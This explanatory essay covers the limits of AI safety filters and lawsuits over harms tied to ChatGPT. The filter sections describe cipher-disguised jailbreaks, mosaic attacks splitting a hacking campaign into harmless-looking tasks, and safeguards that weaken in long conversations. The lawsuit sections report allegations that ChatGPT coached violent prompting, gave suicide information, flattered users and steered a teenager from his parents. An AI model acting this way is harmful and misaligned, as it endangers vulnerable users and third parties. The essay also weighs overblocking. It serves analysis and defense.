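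Existing models can do something similar with simple ciphers. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes an attack inspired by the theorem, in which models decoded and answered requests that their filters had failed to understand. Jaiden Fairoze, who led that work, told the magazine that it used no actual cryptography. In small tests by Ball and colleagues, Meta's Llama Guard filter let through 34 per cent of jailbreak prompts in plain text and 88 per cent when a simple cipher disguised them. This supports the claim that weak filters miss what a stronger model can read. However, a filter can learn to decode a simple cipher, but it still couldn't open a time-lock puzzle.

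Checking the model's reply would stop some of these attacks, because a filter can recognize plainly written bomb instructions whatever prompt produced them. Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit for replies whose harm is hard to recognize, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. They show that a model could produce harmful replies that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. This result again uses a specially built model, and the harm appears only after the outside world has done far more computing than the filter could.

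### Filters that rewrite the prompt

Some defenses try to make a dangerous prompt safe by rewriting it before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that no such defense can simultaneously leave safe prompts unchanged, make every prompt safe, and rewrite similar prompts in similar ways. They checked the proof by computer.

Suppose every prompt has a danger score, and prompts that score below 0.5 are safe. The defense must leave safe prompts unchanged, including those that score 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If these prompts get closer and closer to one that scores exactly 0.5, the defense must leave that prompt unchanged too, because it treats similar prompts alike. That prompt is not safe, but it may be only borderline. Bhatt and colleagues need further assumptions, including that danger rises steeply near the boundary, to prove that clearly unsafe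 prompts also get through.

This result doesn't apply when a provider refuses a prompt instead of rewriting it. Bhatt and colleagues say their main theorem doesn't cover classifiers that block prompts, filters on the output, human review or safety training. Anthropic's classifiers block requests, so the theorem has little bearing on them.

### From the worst case to a real attacker

None of these proofs gives the success rate of a real attack. Amer and colleagues show that a filter can be wrong about infinitely many replies and still almost never make a mistake in ordinary use. For any probability distribution over replies and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden reply and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. This filter allows a large finite set of common permitted replies and blocks everything else. But for an undecidable rule, no single algorithm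 can build such a filter for every set of common replies.

An attacker doesn't choose requests at random, however, so a filter with a low average error can still have a serious weakness. Amer and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the expected loss per use by multiplying the chance that a user is hostile, the chance that the attack succeeds, and the smallest loss from a successful attack. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is hostile and one attack in 100 succeeds. If a successful attack costs a lamp shop $200, the expected loss is 0.02 cents per use, which the shop could accept. For a provider worried about biological weapons, a successful attack might cause $1 billion in damage. The expected loss would then be at least $1,000 per use, too much for the provider to accept the same filter.

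Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a minimum rate of harmful output in real models. As they gave filters more compute, the rate fell and then leveled off above zero. But they identified harmful replies by keyword, so scoring errors may account for some of the remaining cases. Tests with adaptive attackers are better evidence of what current filters miss.

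Another reply to Ball and colleagues is that a provider can use a filter as strong as its model. Such a filter could open any puzzle that the model could open in the same time. Ball and colleagues set this option aside because someone would then have to make the filter safe, and could use it in place of the model. That argument is weaker for a hosted model because the provider can run a second copy solely to check the first, as OpenAI did in its tests of instruction ranking. The check takes more computing, and the copy may share the model's weaknesses, but an imperfect check can still be useful.

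The provider can also access the model's internal activity, which the filters in the theorem cannot. A probe like Anthropic's could detect a harmful request after the model has decoded it, even if no outside filter could read the original prompt. Ball and colleagues' proof therefore supports building safeguards into the model, which is close to their conclusion that judgment can't be separate from intelligence. Quanta Magazine's headline that AI protections will always have holes is too broad if it includes these safeguards.

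A provider can also cap the time a model spends on each reply. The model then can't solve puzzles that take longer, but it may also fail at long, legitimate tasks. Records from several conversations may reveal a mosaic attack that no single conversation shows. The provider can close an account after repeated attempts, but an attacker with many accounts can spread the requests among them. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of expecting better classifiers to solve it.

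### Guarantees that remain possible

Some rules are simple enough for software to enforce perfectly. Amer and colleagues identify several, and Glukhov and colleagues add the option of approving all replies in advance. The lamp shop could use them like this:

| Guarantee | How the shop enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A particular string never appears | Software searches the whole reply for LAMP20 before sending it | The model conveys the code in another form |
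| A particular action never happens | Software blocks every call to the address tool after outside text arrives | The model causes harm through an action that the shop allows |
| Every reply comes from an approved list | Staff write the list and the model only picks from it | The model picks the wrong reply, or its choices carry a coded message |
| A program takes no forbidden action | The shop accepts only programs with a fixed time limit and tests each one in isolation | The shop forgot to forbid a harmful action |

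Blocking an action is often much easier than predicting it. No filter can determine for every possible program whether it will ever change an address, but software that controls the address tool can stop a program when it tries. Amer and colleagues show that this works perfectly if the software sees every action and can stop each one. That condition can be hard to meet, as EchoLeak and SearchLeak show. Microsoft had blocked outside servers but overlooked its own services that would contact them.

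A rule can also be bad even when it is enforced perfectly. Amer and colleagues point out that blocking more text isn't necessarily safer, because a filter may withhold a warning or remedy that someone needs. For example, a strict ban on discussing toxic substances would stop the lamp assistant from telling a customer how to clean up a broken bulb.

For rules about meaning, they recommend stating an acceptable error rate and the kinds of use and attacker it applies to. The shop could promise that no email will change a delivery address without the customer's approval, because ordinary software can enforce that. It should not promise that the assistant will never mislead anyone. Instead, it could publish how often the assistant gave wrong answers in a test, and whether the testers were ordinary customers or people trying to deceive it.

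## OpenAI's monitoring of accounts and the users it flagged

A provider's account records can reveal a forbidden task that an attacker has split across many conversations. OpenAI monitors ChatGPT accounts and bans some of the people it flags. It now faces lawsuits from people who believe it should have warned them or called the police.

### What an account shows that a conversation doesn't

A context window normally holds one conversation, so if a user asks for help with a bomb in 40 new conversations, the model may refuse each time with no sign of the earlier attempts. The provider's records link all 40 refusals to that user, and can also show when he was active, what he uploaded, and whether he shares a payment card or network address with a banned account. The fake accounts that distillers use to copy Claude may likewise look ordinary until someone compares them.

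A provider can see less about individual users when they reach its model through a developer's product. All the lamp shop's requests arrive under the shop's own account, so a thief's test messages are mixed with those of honest customers. In its 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI therefore asks developers to include a safety identifier, a scrambled version of the customer's username, with each request. OpenAI can then block one customer without blocking the whole shop.

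Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes a case where account records mattered. Anthropic believes that a group working for the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defenses. They broke each attack into small technical jobs that a real tester might request, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

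This was close to the mosaic attack that Glukhov and colleagues had described. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. The traffic as a whole looked nothing like a normal security test, with thousands of requests, often several per second, aimed at unrelated organizations. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. By then the attackers had broken into a few of their targets. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders cannot verify much of its account.

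### From an automated flag to the police

*Madison Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a lawsuit over a shooting in Florida, quotes an August 2025 post in which OpenAI described how it handles threats against other people. Automated systems look for users who seem to be planning to harm others and send their conversations to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police. At the time, it did not report users to the police if they threatened to harm only themselves, because it considered those conversations especially private.

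OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, from April 2026, describes a further stage in which a limited number of cases are investigated more deeply. Staff assess the risk using structured criteria and can consult experts in mental health and behavior. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

According to its 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI emails a warning to businesses whose traffic repeatedly triggers the classifiers for dangerous biology. If the traffic continues, usually for a week, OpenAI cuts off their access to the model. A user who loses an account can appeal, and OpenAI reviews appeals case by case.

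All of this depends on what the provider keeps. The main periods that OpenAI and Anthropic had published by late 2025 were:

| Data | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversation | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Up to 30 days |
| Developer's requests to OpenAI, in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days by default |
| Requests from developers whom OpenAI has approved for zero data retention | Not kept, apart from exceptions such as suspected images of child abuse |
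| Claude conversation that Anthropic has flagged as a violation | Up to two years, and the classifier's scores up to seven |

The law can require longer storage. Zero data retention suits hospitals and law firms, whose prompts may contain other people's secrets. OpenAI can still run classifiers on these customers' requests as they arrive, but nobody can review the requests together later. OpenAI partly makes up for this by choosing which customers get zero data retention.

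### An account restored after one day

A San Francisco woman filed *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) in a California state court on 9 April over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. She alleges that GPT-4o, the model he used, convinced him that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. He also had it write dozens of reports about her in the style of a psychologist. One gave him an integrity score of 96 per cent and her 26 per cent. She alleges that he sent such material to her family, friends and managers.

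On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it labeled "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it told him the deactivation had been a mistake, apologized, and restored his access.

In November Doe wrote to OpenAI, naming the man she described as her stalker, and asked the company to ban him permanently. A support employee replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial.

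Doe had not seen his chats when she sued. She relied mainly on the reports he had sent her and on his emails with OpenAI, on which he had secretly copied her. Because she quotes the emails, they are good evidence that OpenAI deactivated the account, upheld that decision and then reversed it, but much weaker evidence of its reasons. Doe alleges that a human reviewer restored the account despite conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion". However, the email restoring his access doesn't mention a reviewer, and she got that title from a screenshot he sent about four weeks later, so the conversation may not have existed when OpenAI restored the account.

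OpenAI suspended the account again on 8 April 2026, the day before Doe sued. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the company says it acted when it first learned of the situation. That claim is hard to reconcile with its reply to Doe in November. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. He issued the order as an emergency measure to protect Doe and did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable.

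### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account the previous June. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, told Canadian ministers in a letter that an automated system had detected the account, and that human reviewers had then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned her but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral to the police. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name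 became public. It then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

OpenAI itself has acknowledged these facts. The dispute is mostly about who made the decision, why, and what ChatGPT wrote afterwards. Survivors, victims' families and the province have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) report the competing accounts:

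| Question | What plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided against calling the police? | Investigators recommended a referral, and the company rejected it twice | Reviewers found that the account did not meet the threshold, and Altman was not involved |
| Why? | Concern for OpenAI's reputation and valuation played a part | These concerns played no part |
| How did ChatGPT respond to her? | It advised her to present violent prompts as fiction and discussed firearms and mass-casualty planning | It refused over 1,800 prompts and recommended professional help over 500 times |
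| Did updates in fall 2025 make violent content easier to get? | Yes | No, she disliked the new version and her use fell by over 90 per cent |

The claim that leaders overruled their staff began with the Wall Street Journal. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, the law firm that represents Doe, summarizes the newspaper's report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province's lawsuit cites the newspaper's sources for its claim about Altman and other leaders, so the lawsuit isn't independent confirmation of that claim.

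OpenAI's figure of 1,800 refusals helps the company show that the model often followed its rules. But the figure also helps the plaintiffs, because account monitoring should find a user who triggers that many refusals. How much it helps them depends on when the refusals occurred and how many came from the second account.

Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. The company has also loosened its criteria so that reviewers can refer a user who never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI found the June account today, it would report it. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds.

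In the letter, O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months" before February 26, so some of it probably came before the shooting. If so, and if OpenAI still had the records, it could have applied the new standard to its most serious earlier bans. That would have meant rereading a small number of accounts that its staff had already judged dangerous enough to close.

### Why most flags are false alarms

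Rare dangers cause the same problem for account monitoring as for Anthropic's classifiers. O'Leary says ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose that 500 million people use it in a given month, that 500 of them are planning serious violence, and that an automated system flags 90 per cent of those 500 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | People planning violence | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
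| Users | 500 | About 500 million |
| Flagged by software | 450 | About 500,000 |
| Referred after human review | 405 | About 5,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. The rest are for innocent users such as novelists, gamers, hunters and students writing about wars. Reading every flagged account, at ten minutes each, would take about 520 full-time reviewers. The last row shows the result if these reviewers recognize 90 per cent of the real plans and clear 99 per cent of the innocent users. Even then, the police receive the names of about 12 innocent users for every dangerous one, and 95 of the 500 dangerous users go unreported.

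The rates are invented, but any realistic ones would cause a similar problem. This is a good reason not to send automated flags straight to the police, but a weaker defense of the decision about Van Rootselaar, because people had already read her conversations. In the example, a user has about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous before the software flags anything and about a one-in-13 chance after a reviewer recommends a referral. That seems high enough to justify a call to the local police, who may already know the person, but not an armed raid.

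### The duty to warn

American courts don't usually hold one person responsible for failing to prevent another's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. State law now limits the therapist's liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable person.

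In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI argues that it has no such duty. It has a reasonable point about scale, since a therapist knows each patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and may not know their real names. But it employs people to judge whether users are dangerous, and tells the public so. Once those people have studied an account, OpenAI's position is closer to the therapist's.

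Doe's case fits the therapist rule best, since she told OpenAI who she was and who was threatening her. Van Rootselaar's case fits less well if, as OpenAI's version of events suggests, she named no identifiable victim in her conversations. Doe also claims negligent entrustment, which doesn't require a duty to warn. That claim is normally made against someone who lends a car to a driver known to be dangerous, and Doe argues that OpenAI did something similar by restoring her ex-boyfriend's account.

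In lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting, plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have noticed the gunman's use of ChatGPT. He killed two people on the campus and injured others on 17 April 2025. Madison Askins, one of the wounded, alleges that ChatGPT identified weapons from his uploads, explained how to operate them, and told him when the student union was busy. She argues that OpenAI should have flagged these conversations, restricted his account or reported him.

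Askins cites OpenAI's published description of its review process to show that the company could have acted. But OpenAI published it four months after the shooting, so her lawyers still have to establish what the company was doing in April. Other plaintiffs include a widow and a second survivor, Reese Gourley, who sued in August 2026. Florida has brought its own consumer-protection suit, which a federal judge returned to state court in September without deciding the merits.

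In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of the suits. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarizes the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. If Askins's account of the chats is accurate, OpenAI's software probably could have detected what he planned, though its employees may not have known.

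The widow has also answered a free-speech defense, arguing that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Courts have barely begun to address this defense. In May 2025, in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, another federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if later courts disagree, the defense would be stronger against claims about what ChatGPT wrote than against claims that OpenAI failed to act on what it knew.

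If courts hold OpenAI liable only for dangers that its staff discovered, it has a reason to review fewer accounts. If they hold it liable for everything it should have discovered, it has a reason to scan every conversation and report anything doubtful. Both problems would be reduced if OpenAI's duty began when a reviewer confirmed a serious risk, and a separate rule required it to run a reasonable review process. As of 8 December 2026, the court hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases had not ruled on liability and was due to hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027.

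### The objection from privacy

These plaintiffs want more monitoring, but many users dislike it. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that many people were angry when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that reviewers could send conversations to the police. In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action over human review. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they claim that workers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI therefore misled them about privacy.

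In a different privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the user consented by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). Such consent may satisfy a court, but it is a poor guide to what people expect when they tell a chatbot about an illness or a divorce. The purpose of the review matters too. Someone might accept a trained employee reading a conversation that software has flagged for violence, but still object to a contractor reading an ordinary one.

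Privacy also affects who can see the records after a crime. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) is to disclose user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for Van Rootselaar's chats, and OpenAI refused, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). The company later asked the California court to keep the chats secret in the lawsuits, citing the RCMP investigation, the province's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications.

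On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected that request and allowed only narrow redactions of material such as guidance on making weapons. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If other judges go further and decide that the Act doesn't apply, users will have less protection for their chats than for their email.

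OpenAI could make some improvements without reading any more private conversations. It could have a second reviewer check any decision to restore an account it closed for violence, and give people who report a stalker a named contact and a deadline for a decision. Doe's message in November included the man's name, his email address and a description of what he was doing, so OpenAI did not need to scan anyone's chats to find him.

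## Raine v. OpenAI and the defence that the user broke the rules

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns the death of a ChatGPT user, whereas the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University concern people whom users harmed. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI answered that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms. This defence matters beyond this case because providers' terms forbid most of the harmful things people do with a model.

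### What the family alleges

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, he was confiding in ChatGPT about his anxiety by late fall. The family alleges that the chatbot later gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from turning to his parents, and offered to help him write a note. They claim that OpenAI sold a defective product, failed to warn of its dangers, and acted negligently.

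Much of the complaint concerns the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The family objects to a memory feature that stored personal details and was on by default, to language that imitated empathy, and to a tendency to flatter users and keep them talking. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week so it could launch the model a day before a Google event.

OpenAI's published rules for its models are part of the evidence. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told the model to refuse content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. In the first Model Spec, in May 2024, it told the model to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations, but still told the model not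 to encourage or enable it.

The complaint overstates the first change by describing the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The rule's wording is narrower and need not cover a user who admits to suicidal thoughts. A flat refusal could also leave someone in crisis without help. In September 2025, a group of clinicians proposed a better response in an open letter. ChatGPT would say at once that it isn't human and can't give the support the person needs, then direct them to someone they trust or, in the United States, to the 988 crisis line.

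The allegation about monitoring is harder for OpenAI to answer. The family says OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation, although OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material.

### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes its argument that any injuries resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The company pointed out that its terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. The terms also forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

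Metz reports in *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death by suicide* that OpenAI counted more than 100 times when ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or people he trusted. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

| OpenAI's position | The family's position |
|---|---|
| Adam got around the safeguards | ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in a first exchange |
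| ChatGPT directed him to help over 100 times | It also kept him talking and steered him away from his parents |
| He had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT | ChatGPT encouraged those thoughts and gave him practical information |
| GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing | OpenAI rushed the testing and relied on single prompts |

The claims about the number of referrals and about the harmful replies may both be true, since a model can give a crisis number in one message and dangerous information in another. The full chat logs should show how often each happened. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accuses the family of quoting selectively and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In an update that December, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

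### The case in December 2026

On 3 February 2026, a judge combined *Raine* with 11 other lawsuits in a coordinated proceeding. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The order also paused all 12 cases until the court system assigned a judge to run them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits on 14 October and expect them to join the proceeding.

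The Raines have demanded a jury trial, and in July Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) described the case as headed for one. But no trial date or ruling on the merits had emerged by early December 2026.

Other courts may reach some of the same questions first. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over his death while a state case over hers continued. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the judge doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

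### Whether a chatbot is a product

Whether a chatbot is a product determines which law applies. Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that classifying a chatbot as a product would bring in a large body of existing law, which allows punitive damages in some cases.

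A provider can argue that it supplies words as a service, and that courts don't treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in an encyclopedia of mushrooms, after two people who relied on it became seriously ill. Otherwise, publishers might have had to guarantee every fact they printed.

The family can reply that they object to features OpenAI built and supplied in the same form to millions of people. Even the *Winter* court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools.

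*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle on undisclosed terms in January 2026, before any jury had decided the case. The ruling doesn't bind the California court hearing *Raine*.

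Conway's distinction works well for a missing age check or a memory feature that is on by default. It works less well for flattery, which may result from OpenAI's design and training but reaches the user only as words. The Raines' strongest product claims therefore concern the features around the model, although their most disturbing evidence is what the model wrote.

If the claims survive, the design can be found defective under either of two California tests. Under the first, it is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the family shows that the design caused the injury, OpenAI must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

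### Misuse that the maker could foresee

In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so unusual that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A lamp maker can foresee that a child will pull on the cord, so a line in the manual forbidding this won't protect the maker if the lamp tips over too easily. The maker probably isn't responsible if someone takes the lamp apart and builds a heater from the pieces.

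By this standard, OpenAI will struggle to call Adam's use unforeseeable. OpenAI forbids people to use ChatGPT for self-harm, so it has plainly thought of the possibility. The Model Spec set out how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users, and OpenAI's software had flagged Adam's messages. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans. That argument would be weaker here, because Adam openly discussed his intentions with ChatGPT.

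OpenAI has a better argument about causation. It can accept that suicidal teenagers use ChatGPT and still argue that Adam got around safeguards that would otherwise have worked, and that his risk began years earlier. California courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that ends a defendant's responsibility, unless the defendant's conduct caused a mental state in which the person couldn't control the impulse. A jury would need the chat logs and expert evidence to decide this.

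A jury could also find both sides partly at fault and reduce the damages. It would judge Adam's conduct by the care expected of someone his age. His parents accept that he could easily get past the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions. OpenAI can argue that he deliberately circumvented the safeguards, while the family can ask why a safeguard for teenagers was so easy to bypass.

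### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, that complicates its defence. OpenAI explained that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

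This fits the results of many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of invented exchanges weakened refusals. A lonely user who talks to ChatGPT for hours also fills the context window with text that can make the model depart from its training, even though he isn't attacking it.

Circumvention implies that someone set out to defeat a working safeguard. If the safeguard weakens through ordinary use, the user may have only kept talking, which the product encouraged. OpenAI's defence is therefore strongest for replies that followed a false explanation from the user and weakest for replies that followed only a long conversation.

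Experts could test whether the length of the conversation or Adam's explanations led the model to answer. They could put his questions to the same version of GPT-4o many times, with and without the earlier conversation, and with and without his explanations. If the model refused in a new conversation but answered in the long one without any false explanation, the length would be the more likely cause. If it answered only after a false explanation, OpenAI's account would be more plausible.

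The complaint cites cruder evidence from OpenAI's document on GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on one category of single-prompt self-harm test, but 73.5 per cent on a test that used conversations of several turns. The second test may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole difference. But a perfect score on single prompts was poor evidence of safety for someone who used ChatGPT for hours a day.

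A heavy user would probably receive some unsafe responses even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose that ChatGPT responds safely to 99 per cent of messages about self-harm, and that each response is independent of the others. Over 377 messages, the chance of at least one unsafe response is about 98 per cent. OpenAI's 100 referrals are also limited evidence of safety, because good responses don't make up for a dangerous one.

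The Raines use OpenAI's admission to argue that consumers would not expect safety features to fail during normal use. But they also call the admission a distraction from OpenAI's decision to drop the refusal rule. These arguments can both be right, although they point to different remedies. A stricter rule would help little if the model stopped following it after 200 messages.

OpenAI has since worked on the problem. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May 2026 the company announced safeguards that look for signs of risk emerging over time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that these safeguards improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39 per cent on GPT-5.5 Instant.

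The Raines may be able to use these improvements as evidence in court. California law stops plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, but in 1974 the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. OpenAI could still reply that a safeguard available in 2026 wasn't practical in 2024.

### What terms of use can bind a minor to

OpenAI says that Adam broke its terms of use, and it cites a clause in which users accept that they use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". Its best argument is that a person can't use a service for months and then reject its terms. Some American courts have used this reasoning to hold minors to a website's terms, such as those on where they can sue.

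The family has a strong answer to this defence under California law. A minor can cancel most contracts before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, and if he dies in that period, his heirs or representative can cancel them. California courts are also reluctant to let companies use standard terms to escape strict liability for injuring consumers, so the "sole risk" clause would probably fail even if Adam had been an adult.

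The terms may still matter as evidence, because OpenAI can use them to show that it warned users. A warning's weight depends on whether anyone was likely to read it and what else the company did. The complaint alleges that OpenAI let minors open accounts without checking their age or asking a parent. An unenforced consent rule is better evidence that the company knew teenagers needed protection than that it protected them. *Garcia* offers no guidance on this, because Conway's ruling didn't depend on Character.AI's terms.

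### Section 230 and text that the model writes

OpenAI also invokes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. The protection covers information from another "information content provider", which the law defines as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

OpenAI can argue that a model is a tool that responds to its users and draws on text that other people wrote. Courts have protected search engines that display short extracts from other sites, and a chatbot's answer can look like a longer version of those extracts. Without protection, a provider could face a lawsuit over any of billions of replies that no employee has read.

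But ChatGPT writes new sentences, and the company that trained it is at least partly responsible for them. The family can also argue that its claims are about ChatGPT's design rather than publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The court held that Section 230 didn't apply because the parents were suing over Snap's own design.

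*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) separates extractive generation, which reproduces existing passages, from abstractive generation, which puts material into new words. The distinction suggests that the lamp shop looks more like a host when its assistant quotes the courier's email word for word than when the assistant writes its own advice about the parcel, which the shop can't easily attribute to the courier. The replies at issue in *Raine* are mostly abstractive, so OpenAI's Section 230 defence looks weak.

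Courts have given little guidance on whether Section 230 protects AI-generated text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that it might not, but his remark was not a ruling. Character.AI didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

### Whether output is protected speech

A provider can raise a free-speech defence without claiming that its model has rights, because the First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court relied on the First Amendment to reject a suit by parents whose son had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. If courts award damages for conversations about suicide, providers may refuse to discuss it at all, including with people who would benefit.

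The family can argue that a private reply to one teenager who has described his plans differs from a song recorded for the public. Courts also allow some limits on speech that gives people practical help in causing death. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the state could not punish people for encouraging or advising suicide, but could punish them for assisting it, even through words. If a California court drew a similar line, replies that gave Adam practical information would receive less protection than those that only sympathized with him.

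In *Garcia*, Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, but she let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive speech, so the company could still raise the speech defence later in the case. The case settled before she could decide the question fully.

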